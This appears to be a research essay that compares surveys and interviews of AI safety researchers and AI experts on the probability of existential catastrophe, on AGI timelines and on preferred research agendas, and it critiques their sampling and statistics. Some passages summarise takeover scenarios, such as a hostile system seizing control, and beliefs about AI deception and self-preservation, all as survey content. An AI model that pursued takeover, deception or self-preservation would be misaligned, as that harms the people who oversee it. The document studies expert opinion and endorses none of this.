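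Some of the gap on question 1 may come from how people read it. One OpenAI respondent, who answered 15%, imagined the ten thousand researchers handing a blueprint to separate builders, who might not follow it. If the researchers had built the AI system themselves, this person would have answered about 30%, the same as on question 2 and higher than the lowest MIRI answer to question 1. A MIRI respondent who answered 50% had pictured alignment research going "much better", but not an ideal effort by the whole of civilisation. But on question 2, the lowest MIRI answer was 66% and the highest OpenAI answer was 30%, so a few different readings would not close the gap.

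MIRI's answers also account for much of the earlier contrast between technical and strategy researchers, which may largely have been a difference between MIRI and everyone else. All five MIRI respondents ticked the technical box (one also ticked strategy) and gave a probability above 10% for question 1. Without them, the technical researchers in the first table split evenly, with five above 10% and five at or below it.

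### A similar survey with a much lower median

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett put similar questions to much of the same community in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), nine months before Bensinger's survey. They invited 135 researchers at safety and governance organisations, along with some independent ones, and 75 (56%) answered. The mean estimated probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 23%, and the median was 10%.

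Bensinger's question about AI systems that do not do what people want produced a median three times as high as this one, even though this question also covered wars and deliberate misuse and so should have produced higher figures. MIRI employees seem to explain little of the difference. They made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey and only 1 of 43 in the earlier one, but removing the five known MIRI respondents from his data lowers the mean answer to question 2 only from 40% to 35% and leaves the median at 30%.

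The two medians differ by a factor of three, even though the surveys polled overlapping groups less than a year apart. The answer format may have contributed to the gap. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett offered a list of probabilities, with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem more normal. Bensinger gave respondents a blank box. Some of his respondents may also have known that he considered the risk high, which he suggests could have influenced them. The two surveys also went to partly different organisations.

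Clarke, Carlier and Schuett were mainly interested in how a catastrophe would happen. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused one and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. In the first scenario, a single hostile system quickly becomes powerful enough to take over the world. In the second, many systems learn during training to seek influence and later turn on people. In the third, systems pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about. The fourth is a war made worse by AI, and the fifth is deliberate misuse of AI.

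The median answers were almost the same for all five scenarios, between 10% and 12.5%, with 20% for other scenarios. Individual respondents disagreed a lot. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the options. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain).

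This matters for comparing agendas because alignment research is aimed mainly at the first three scenarios. Suppose two researchers both put the total risk at 20%, but one attributes 90% of it to misaligned systems and the other only 20%. Their estimates for the kind of catastrophe that alignment work might prevent are then 18% and 4%, but they would give the same answer to a survey that asks only for the total. The median respondent attributed half of the total to the three misalignment scenarios, so differences like this could easily be common.

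Clarke and colleagues also found that 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the first scenario since their first year of working on AI safety or governance. Respondents gave this probability on the assumption that a catastrophe had already happened, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that experience makes researchers more hopeful. Someone could have lowered it while becoming more worried overall. As Clarke and colleagues point out, respondents may have come to think that other scenarios would happen first.

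Respondents also estimated the risk over the next 50 years, with a mean of 12% and a median of 5%. On average, then, they placed about half of the total risk after 2070. Their mean estimate was 32% for a world in which people influenced by effective altruism, longtermism or rationalism did no further work on AI safety and governance. That is nine points higher than for the real world, so on average they expected this work to help. They did not say which kind of research would help. The published results are a shortened version with no breakdown by research agenda or field, and the full version was available on request.

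### McLean's interviews

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews that Euan McLean conducted with 17 people between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked them about the future of AI and what the safety community should do. FAR AI, an alignment research nonprofit that employed two of the participants, funded the project. The interviews could have been the best evidence on the group claim, because the participants were named and their jobs were public. Nanda led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and Nora Belrose led one at EleutherAI, an open-source research group. Hubinger was already at Anthropic, and Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research.

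McLean's list of questions included requests for a best guess at the probability of an existential catastrophe and a 60% or 90% confidence interval for the date of the first human-level AI, defined as a system that can do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a person. Not everyone discussed these numbers, and many objected that asking for a probability of disaster was not useful. McLean presents the estimates in charts without grouping them by agenda.

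Belrose is the only named person for whom the text gives a probability of catastrophe. She put an AI takeover at around 1% and was more worried about extreme and permanent inequality, which she put at around 5%. As an interpretability researcher with a low estimate, she fits the popular story, but she is only one example. Daniel Filan, then a doctoral student at CHAI, thought human-level AI was possible within ten years and would have found it strange if it were more than a hundred years away. He did not think exact numbers would add much.

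Interpretability was the most popular research direction in the interviews, with six people in favour and two against. Nanda called it "big if true". Hubinger supported it because he thought nothing else could rule out deception, and he found it hard to imagine success without it unless people got lucky.

People can also support experiments for equally gloomy reasons. Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's grants for technical research, was one of four people enthusiastic about black-box tests of how models behave. She thought such tests might deliver up to 85% of what was needed, while interpretability might deliver all of it after some breakthroughs, but there might not be enough time for those. Someone who reasons this way favours hands-on work because they expect AI soon, which is also a common reason for pessimism.

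Seven participants expected the first human-level AI to resemble existing language models, and four expected something quite different. Two of the seven wanted to concentrate on current models whether or not those models were likely to be the ones that mattered, because nobody can yet study a system built with some future approach.

Nine participants thought the safety community had relied too much on abstract arguments, and four made a similar complaint about the community's research. Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR AI expected several theoretical programmes, including Wentworth's, to be of little help. Hubinger defended MIRI's older work, arguing that researchers then had no capable general-purpose models to test. He added that the best work was now all empirical, because better models had made good experiments much easier. He gave no sign that he had also become more hopeful.

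McLean approached several members of MIRI, which had come under criticism, but none was available. In Bensinger's survey, MIRI had supplied the highest estimates and the clearest link to theory, so the interviews lack the people who would have made a comparison informative. McLean chose participants for varied opinions and backgrounds, for seniority, and for being easy to reach, and says that they do not necessarily represent the field.

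One commenter on the forum version of *Big Picture AI Safety* still objected that the selection included too many people from AI companies and the circle around Open Philanthropy, who were generally more optimistic than people at places like MIRI. The commenter also thought it included too many technical researchers, and described them as the most optimistic about technical alignment and more likely to prefer empirical to conceptual work. This is close to the popular claim about experimenters and theorists, but the commenter offered it as an opinion, without data.

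One person questioned, in a reply, whether a "representative sample" of AI safety had a definite meaning. It could be a random draw from everyone who has ever worked on the subject, or a sample that gives more weight to influential people or to people whose judgement the author respects. They thought that projects like McLean's should openly use editorial discretion. That is reasonable advice for a set of interviews, but it doesn't solve the problem as easily for a survey that compares average risk estimates, because the averages depend on which of these populations the survey is meant to represent.

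Another commenter noticed two sets of complaints about the safety movement. Some participants wanted it to be less theoretical, less extreme and less keen on a pause in AI development, while others wanted more independence from AI companies and more attention to policy. The commenter suspected that each group was complaining about the other. If so, researchers who prefer experiments would tend to hold milder views in general. But Adam Gleave, the head of FAR AI, complained about long, abstract arguments and also wanted more voices independent of the companies, so at least one participant belonged to both groups.

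Bensinger's data do not support the first commenter's picture of technical researchers either, at least on risk. In 2021, respondents who ticked only the technical box gave higher estimates than those who ticked only the strategy box. Their estimates were still higher without the known MIRI staff, with a median of 20% on question 1 compared with 12% for the strategy group. The commenter may have been thinking mainly of people who run experiments at large companies, while Bensinger's technical group also included MIRI's theorists, who were among the most pessimistic people in his survey.

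## Surveys that asked which research deserves more effort

Researchers can also look for a link between research and outlook by asking people which kinds of research they want more of. The answers could test the preference claim if the same people also gave risk estimates, but neither of the two most useful surveys has all the data needed. In 2024 AE Studio collected ratings of research directions but no risk estimates. In 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security collected risk estimates but treated technical safety research as a single item.

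### AE Studio's ratings of promise

AE Studio is a for-profit company that also does alignment research. In early 2024 it posted a questionnaire on LessWrong, a web forum popular with alignment researchers, and about 125 people answered. Berg and colleagues, who ran the survey, wanted a broad picture of the field, so they asked about personality and moral values as well as alignment. In the last part, respondents used five-point scales to rate how promising they found various research directions and how far they agreed with statements about the field. They also predicted how the community as a whole would answer.

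Respondents were keenest on evaluations and interpretability, followed by practical work such as removing deception, fine-tuning models and keeping their goals stable. Plans to have AI systems solve the problem ranked third. Theory, which included provably safe designs and corrigibility (the study of AI systems that let people correct them), came last. These groups roughly follow the four headings of the 2023 annual review, so theory is the only one of the four agendas with its own rating. Evaluations and interpretability share a rating, and control has none of its own.

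MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, found much the same ranking among applicants and prospective mentors for its summer 2024 programme. It reported this in a comment on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer version of the write-up that also covers a parallel survey of effective altruists. The agreement makes it less likely that the ranking resulted from who saw the questionnaire, although the survey's respondents and the MATS group probably overlap.

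Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers like evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. This is a guess, since the survey did not ask respondents for their reasons. AE Studio also has an interest in the answer, because it favours neglected approaches and expects most of them to fall under theory. Its warning against abandoning theory because of these ratings is still reasonable, since an unpopular approach can be a good one.

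Rating research as promising is also different from wanting it to get more funding. Discussing the parallel survey, Berg pointed out that respondents could call every cause "very promising" but could hardly make them all top priorities. A commenter on the *Key takeaways* post, who works on a much larger survey of effective altruists, said that "promising" can also suggest something at an early stage. The larger survey asked about priorities, and its most engaged respondents put AI risk and biosecurity first, while AE Studio's sample of effective altruists rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk. The samples also differed, so the wording may not explain the whole contrast. Even so, it would be unwise to treat the alignment ratings as a list of what researchers want funders to support.

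### Gloomy on one question, hopeful on another

Most of AE Studio's respondents did not think alignment research was on track to solve the problem before AGI, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Most did not expect AGI within five years (by early 2029), though the write-up does not define AGI.

Berg and colleagues report no probability of catastrophe, and none of these answers can replace one. The pause question deliberately combined a full pause with a slowdown. Berg explained that the distinction did not matter because the team wanted to know whether researchers found the current pace acceptable.

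On another item, respondents were fairly hopeful, or at least not pessimistic, that researchers would make significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives. The same people therefore appear hopeful when asked about progress but pessimistic when asked whether the field will solve alignment. A comparison between supporters of theory and supporters of experiments could easily depend on which question it used.

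Respondents also misjudged each other's views. They underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making progress, and they wrongly thought most of the community expected AGI within five years. Impressions of what colleagues believe are sometimes accurate, and respondents predicted the ranking of research directions very well. But the popular story that experimenters are hopeful and theorists are gloomy is also such an impression, so widespread agreement with it is poor evidence that it is true.

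### Who the respondents were

AE Studio promised to give $40 to charity for each eligible respondent and gave $3,720, which is enough for 93 people rather than 125. The amounts listed for each charity also correspond to 93 people. According to a footnote in *Key takeaways*, only researchers with current grant funding were eligible, which explains most of the gap. Berg gave the number of participants as 124 and said that about 80% had some funding, which would be about 99 people. The other six or so may have answered late, since AE Studio stopped donating for responses after 9 March 2024 but left the form open, according to an update to its original invitation, *Survey for alignment researchers!*

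The figures are therefore consistent, but about a quarter of the "alignment researchers" in the headline number either had no grant for their work or answered after the donations had ended. The invitation was also broad. When a reader asked whether having taken only an introductory course made someone an alignment researcher, AE Studio encouraged anyone associated with alignment to take part.

One reader who had abandoned the questionnaire halfway expected the respondents to be mainly junior people with time to spare. The survey team replied that about 75% of respondents had done alignment work for more than a year, and that the sample included people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Both could be right, because a second-year researcher is still fairly junior and the list of employers shows only that at least one person from each took part. Most respondents were under 30, though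 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

Another respondent heard about the survey in the chat channel of AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was then short of money, and filled it in largely for the donation. They were not sure they deserved to be called an alignment researcher. The camp received 37 of the 93 donations. Berg replied that only seven participants reported being involved with the camp, and that others may have chosen it because it had publicly asked for funds.

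The same respondent used AE Studio's online tool to check whether experience made a difference, and found that about 55% of those who had published a paper supported a pause or slowdown, compared with about 75% of those who had not. The size of the majority therefore depends on who counts as a researcher.

### One correlation with support for theory

The write-up reports one personal characteristic that went with support for theory, and it is neither a risk estimate nor a timeline. Respondents answered part of the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, in which people choose between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. Psychologists use the answers to estimate a person's discount rate, *k*, usually with the formula

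value now = amount ÷ (1 + *k* × delay).

Someone with a *k* of 0.01 per day would value $80 in 100 days at $40 today. A more patient person with a *k* of 0.001 would value it at about $73. In AE Studio's data, people with a higher *k* gave theory slightly higher ratings (r = 0.19, p = 0.03).

The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. A correlation of 0.19 is weak, though Berg and colleagues call it moderate. Squaring it gives 0.036, so differences in discounting account for less than 4% of the variation in people's ratings of theory.

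Even this small figure is uncertain. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation starts by converting r to a scale on which the sampling error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3).

For r = 0.19 and n = 125, z is 0.192 and its standard error is 0.091. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 0.015 to 0.370. Converting these limits back gives correlations of about 0.01 and 0.35. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a relationship too weak to matter to a fairly substantial one.

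### Why a p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence here

The survey was exploratory and offered many relationships to choose from, so a p-value of 0.03 is weaker evidence than it would be if the team had set out to test that one relationship.

Berg and colleagues report measuring at least 13 characteristics: five personality traits, three moral values, risk-taking, discounting, self-control, communal orientation and general optimism. They could have compared each of these with the ratings of the four groups of research, for 52 possible correlations. With so many comparisons, some impressive-looking results will appear by luck, which is known as the problem of multiple comparisons. If no real relationships existed and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower among *m* comparisons would be 1 − 0.97^*m*.

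| Comparisons | Number | Chance of at least one result this strong by luck |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting and theory only | 1 | 3% |
| All 13 characteristics and theory | 13 | 33% |
| All 13 characteristics and all four groups of research | 52 | 79% |

These figures are rough, because the comparisons are not independent and the write-up does not say how many the team examined. They still show that a result like this would be unremarkable in a survey of this kind. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With 13 comparisons, the p-value would have to be below about 0.004, which would require a correlation of about 0.26 in a sample this size.

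The same problem affects the team's attempt to predict opinions from personality. They trained a classifier on respondents' scores and checked which characteristics it relied on most. When it predicted how promising respondents considered controlling AI systems, the most important characteristic was their own self-control. Some characteristic had to rank first, so the ranking alone doesn't show a meaningful link. Berg and colleagues describe the whole project as exploratory and ask for more tightly controlled studies to replicate it.

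They also suggest that the link with discounting arises because people who care less about the future may feel less urgency about alignment, and so be more open to research with no immediate use. This is possible, but the opposite result would have been even easier to explain, since theory takes a long time to become useful and patient people might be expected to like it best.

A preference for money now may also have little to do with urgency about AI. Students and researchers without a grant may need the cash, and they may also like theory more than established researchers do. Over 70% of respondents had extremely low discount rates, so the correlation may depend heavily on fewer than 40 people. If the urgency explanation were correct, it would fit the popular story badly, because supporters of theory would be the less alarmed group.

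### What the public data could still show

AE Studio has published the anonymised answers in its code repository, *alignment survey dashboard*. A more relevant test would use them to check whether people who favour theory are less likely to think the field is on track or more likely to expect AGI within five years. Nobody appears to have published such an analysis.

An analyst would first have to separate a preference for theory from general enthusiasm. Suppose Dora gives theory and every other kind of research 5 out of 5, while Emil gives theory 4 and everything else 2. Dora rates theory higher, but only Emil prefers it to other research. People like Dora might also be more inclined to agree that the field is on track, so high ratings for theory could go with optimism even if a preference for theory does not. Subtracting each person's average rating for the other kinds of research from their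 rating for theory would largely solve this.

The analyst should also choose the main comparison before looking at the results, to avoid reporting another chance finding. If the correlation came out at exactly zero, the interval would run from about −0.18 to 0.18. The data could therefore rule out a strong link between a preference for theory and pessimism about progress, but not a weak one.

### Asking which research is underrated

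Some polls have people compare two kinds of research, which avoids the problem of respondents who rate everything highly. In June 2026, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum whether research on alignment to specific values was underrated relative to control (*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, 2026). They used "specific values" to mean any goals for AI systems other than deference to humans.

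Some voters explained their answers. One called control a waste of time because only real alignment would be enough. Another thought both were valuable compared with more popular agendas. Dawn Drescher, who later sat on CaML's panel, saw control as an unreliable stopgap that could buy a few years, but liked it "a lot more than an incomplete alignment solution that can backfire". Drescher's support came from worry about what a half-successful alignment method might do, so support for control isn't necessarily a sign of optimism.

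The next set of statements, CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, came closer to comparing theory with hands-on work. Voters could say whether understanding how language models learn was underrated relative to work on instilling specific behaviours. Neither set of polls asked for a probability of catastrophe.

### The 2026 Summit survey

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, for leading figures in work on existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers surveyed people due to attend and published results for the 59 who agreed to make their answers public. They acknowledge that leaving out the others may have introduced a further bias.

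| Question | Median | Mean | Middle half of answers | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
| Year with a 50% chance of AGI | 2033 | 2034 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |

Nine people put the risk at 70% or higher, which helps to explain why the mean is well above the median. The question did not name AI as the cause. Most respondents probably had AI in mind, but one attributed most of their estimate to the side effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Respondents also understood disempowerment differently. One did not count a future without today's humans as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence. Another thought permanent disempowerment quite likely but not necessarily bad.

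The organisers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A role counts if machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone has adopted them. Because the definition includes manual work, some respondents gave later dates than they would have for office jobs. One put the difference at one to three years.

### Timelines, risk and spending

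Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates. The correlation between the AGI year and the risk estimate was −0.25. The organisers call this weak, although Berg and colleagues call a correlation closer to zero moderate. With 59 respondents, the 95% confidence interval from a Fisher z-transformation is about −0.48 to 0.01.

The interval just includes zero, so the answers fall slightly short of the conventional standard for showing a relationship. They are also compatible with a relationship almost twice as strong as the sample suggests. If the true correlation were −0.25 and both sets of answers followed a bell curve, about 58% of the people with earlier AGI dates would be in the more worried half, compared with 42% of those with later dates. The 2100 deadline probably does little to explain any relationship, since even AGI in 2045 would leave 55 years for a catastrophe.

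The survey also asked whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to various risks, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Work on AI-enabled human takeover, for example a permanent authoritarian state, had the strongest support, with an average of +0.78. Work on misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14, but people who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for it, while those who expected AGI later leaned substantially towards fewer.

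This suggests a link between beliefs and priorities, though multiple comparisons are a concern here too. The organisers asked about several risks and examined the split for misaligned AI after its overall average surprised them. They had not predicted the pattern, and they report no test of the difference between the two groups.

Even if the link is real, it doesn't show that people with different beliefs prefer different research agendas. Misaligned AI takeover is a type of risk that researchers on all four agendas, as well as people who work on policy, are trying to prevent. One respondent with a short timeline might want more control research as a quick stopgap, and another might want more theory because they expect sudden jumps in capability to defeat trial and error, but both would give the same answer. The organisers do not report what kind of work each respondent did, so the results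 cannot test the group claim either. Timelines could also influence both a person's agenda and their risk estimate.

Respondents also chose up to three sub-fields, from 14 options, that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States were the most popular. Technical AI safety research came tenth, with 15%. If everyone had picked three options at random, each would have received about 21%, so technical research did rather badly. But it was a single option that included both interpretability and theory, so the result doesn't distinguish between them. Respondents might also have passed it over because they thought it was hopeless, because they thought it was going well, or because it already had plenty of money.

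The question about risks, which asked what the community should do "on the current margin", was similarly ambiguous. One respondent considered all the risks extremely important and answered mainly according to which were most neglected. A commenter suspected that some people had voted for more of everything, while others had imagined a fixed budget in which any increase required a cut elsewhere. CaML added a note to one of its own questions explaining that it was asking where the next dollar would do the most good, not which area mattered more overall. A similar note would have made the Summit answers easier to interpret.

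### Who was invited and what they had read

The same commenter's more serious objection was that the organisers had invited people who largely shared one set of views about existential risk, then recommended memos by prominent members of that circle. Several of the memos called for more attention to AI-enabled human takeover. When the group favoured this in a poll, the organisers presented the result as the opinion of leaders in AI safety. The commenter guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

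An organiser accepted that the event selected for certain views and that some people had answered after reading the agenda and the memos. The organiser thought many had probably answered before the full agenda was out and before engaging with the memos, but acknowledged not having full data on this. The platform also soon began ranking memos by attendees' votes, and those arguing for more work on risks from aligned AI did very well. That suggests many attendees either already agreed with these memos or found them convincing. If they found them convincing, the memos could have affected the answers of anyone who read them first.

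The objection about the memos mainly concerns the high score for AI-enabled human takeover. It matters less for the correlation between timelines and risk, since a memo about authoritarian states gives no obvious reason to change an AGI date. But the choice of guests affects every result. Another commenter noted that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become leaders in AI safety, which would make the group's timelines shorter and less varied than those of experts in general.

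A third commenter listed five groups that care about existential risk but do not share the outlook the first commenter had described: the people around MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic machine learning researchers, people who study risks from many interacting agents and from society, and the people around Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented at the event, but did not say which. Which groups attended matters a good deal for comparing theorists with experimenters, because the people around MIRI include some of the field's most pessimistic theorists and Anthropic employs many of its experimenters.

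## What surveys of the wider AI research community add

Surveys of alignment researchers seldom record anyone's agenda, but some surveys of AI researchers in general record whether a person works on safety. Their data can be used to test a broader version of the group claim, that the kind of work people do predicts how worried they are. Safety researchers do differ from other respondents in how worried they are, although the clearest example seems to rest on only seven safety researchers. AI researchers in universities hardly differ from those in companies.

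### Safety researchers compared with everyone else

Severin Field emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of those he invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also invited about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from ERA:AI, the Cambridge summer fellowship in which he ran the survey.

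Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and gave no probabilities. Most of the statements were based on objections to AI safety that had come up in earlier interviews with AI experts. The table shows the average ratings. Its third column, which is not in Field's paper, shows each safety average as a fraction.

| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | As a fraction | Academics | Industry staff |
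|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 13/7 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 4.29 | 30/7 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 25/7 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 18/7 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 11/7 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 9/7 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
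| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 26/7 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 15/7 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 33/7 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers clearly rejected the idea that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics and industry staff leaned slightly towards agreeing. The groups were much closer on whether advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves, which is one of the more theoretical arguments for worrying about AI. They were further apart on whether AGI is too distant to matter and whether people could simply switch off a dangerous system.

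None of these ratings can substitute for a risk estimate. Across the whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, because whether a risk is overstated depends on what other people say about it. Someone who puts the risk at 10% but often hears others say 50% could call it overstated and still find it alarming.

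### Seven people, mostly from one fellowship

Field does not state how many safety researchers are behind each average, but it was probably seven, judging by the averages. If seven people each choose a whole number from 1 to 5, their average must be a whole number of sevenths. Rounded to two decimals, it can end only in .00, .14, .29, .43, .57, .71 or .86. All nine averages in the safety column end in one of these. Eight people could not have produced any of the nine. Fourteen could have, but only if their ratings happened to add up to an even number every time.

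The other columns support this reading. The industry averages are all multiples of one fourteenth, and the academic averages fit a group of 55. Field's chart of careers is labelled as covering 111 people, but its percentages fit 86: 57 academics, 14 industry staff, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. Only 87 respondents reached the last third of the survey, so the career question may have come near the end. One of the eight safety researchers presumably left the ratings blank.

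Even with seven people, the gap on overstated risks is too large to put down to luck. Ratings of that statement had a standard deviation of 1.19 across the sample. The standard error of the difference between safety researchers and academics is therefore about

1.19 × √(1/7 + 1/55) = 0.48.

The actual difference, 1.70 points, is more than three and a half times as large. If the two groups held the same views on average, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand surveys. The result is much weaker for the statement that technical researchers should be concerned, where the gap of 0.76 is about 1.7 standard errors.

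But the calculation assumes that the seven were drawn independently from the population of safety researchers, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a single fellowship. People on the same programme passed the same selection process and have probably read and discussed much of the same material. Seven people from an interpretability team at a large AI company might have averaged 2.5, and seven from a theory institute 1.0. This group differed from the academics who answered, but the survey can't show how far safety researchers in general differ from academics. Seven people are also far too few to divide by research agenda.

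### Does reading about alignment make people worry?

Field also asked how well respondents knew four AI safety concepts. One was scalable oversight, or methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Another was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. About 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

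Respondents who knew the concepts tended to be more concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. That correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers, although Field describes the link between unfamiliarity and low concern as strong. With 111 respondents, the correlation's 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to −0.05.

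The safety researchers may account for a good part of even this. They knew the concepts better than other respondents and were far less likely to call the risks overstated, so their presence would create a correlation even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else. The size of this effect is roughly

share in the group × share outside it × gap in familiarity × gap in belief,

with both gaps measured in standard deviations. Seven people are 6.3% of the sample, and on overstated risks they were about 1.4 standard deviations below the others. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations above the others in familiarity, which is a guess, the result is 0.063 × 0.937 × 1.5 × 1.4, or about 0.12. That would be half of the reported correlation. Recalculating it without the safety researchers would show whether the guess is right.

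Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the alignment literature than from disagreeing with it. It is at least as plausible that people's views on AI risk affect whether they read that literature, because those who are already worried have more reason to read it than those who consider the subject silly.

One part of the survey could have helped separate these explanations. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, then asked them to rate the nine statements again. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but the data were too weak to show that the texts had any effect. This is only weak evidence against the idea that unfamiliarity causes scepticism, because reading one short text is a poor substitute for knowing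 a literature and many respondents had dropped out by then.

### Two clusters of belief

Field found that people who expected future AIs to be tools without their own goals were also more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn AIs off. He calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. In the opposing "AI as uncontrollable agent" view, AIs will have self-preservation drives and researchers should worry about catastrophe. Respondents who wanted AGI soon were closer to the first view. Field asked them when people *should* build AGI, so their answers don't show when they expect it.

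Field compares the two clusters with a distinction drawn by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Steinhardt describes an engineering approach to AI safety, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a philosophical approach, which reasons about the limits of very advanced systems and takes thought experiments seriously. This distinction is close to the one between empirical and theoretical alignment work, so if Field's clusters matched it, they would be good evidence for the popular story.

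The survey measured beliefs about AI, familiarity with technical terms and type of employment, but not anyone's approach to research. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts such as Markov random fields, a kind of statistical model, but many people who run experiments on language models every day do not need those concepts. The clusters also group statements rather than people. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, and correlations of that size can easily arise in a population where most people's views are somewhere in the middle.

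### How wording changed the risk estimates

The best source of probability estimates from a large sample is still the survey that AI Impacts ran in October 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and offered them $50 to take part. 2,778 people responded, about 15% of those with a working email address.

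Almost all respondents answered a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They assumed such machines would exist and divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Grace and colleagues also randomly assigned people to one of three questions about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

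| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, given high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

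The last row should not be higher than the second, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction and cannot be more likely than all of them together. The assignment was random, so the two groups should have held much the same views. Their means differ by 3.2 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.2, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps naming a specific cause makes a catastrophe easier to imagine. The survey's 2022 edition produced the same two medians, 5% and 10%.

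The doubling of the median makes the effect look larger than it was. The median was 5% when 47% of respondents gave an answer of at least 10%, and it was 10% when 51% did. Because many people chose round numbers such as 5% or 10%, this difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median. The same could happen in a comparison of theorists and experimenters, so it would need to report more than two medians.

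People who are less used to probabilities can be swayed far more by how a question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million between versions of the question. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of other unlikely events.

Timelines also varied with wording. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2116, although the two milestones are very similar. The form of the question mattered too. People who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while people who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. If a survey of theorists used the first form and a survey of experimenters used the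 second, the theorists' timelines would appear twice as long even if everyone agreed.

### Kind of work and amount of thought

The 2023 survey is less informative about who gave which answer. Respondents named the area of AI they had worked in longest, but the published comparisons of risk estimates do not group them by area. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) compare respondents by workplace, seniority, the region where they studied and how much they had thought about the subject. The anonymised answers are public, so an analyst may be able to compare estimates by area.

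The median estimate for the probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5% among both academics and industry researchers. In Field's results, the two groups' ratings of overstated risks were also close. If contact with commercial AI systems made people hopeful in general, industry researchers should have given lower estimates. Industry researchers were also less likely to respond to the 2023 survey, but since their median was the same, a higher response rate from them would probably not have changed the overall median.

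How much people had thought about the question mattered somewhat more. Those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little or very little. Grace and colleagues warn about a similar result that people may think about the social effects of advanced AI because they are already concerned. The direction of causation is therefore unclear, as it is in Field's correlations.

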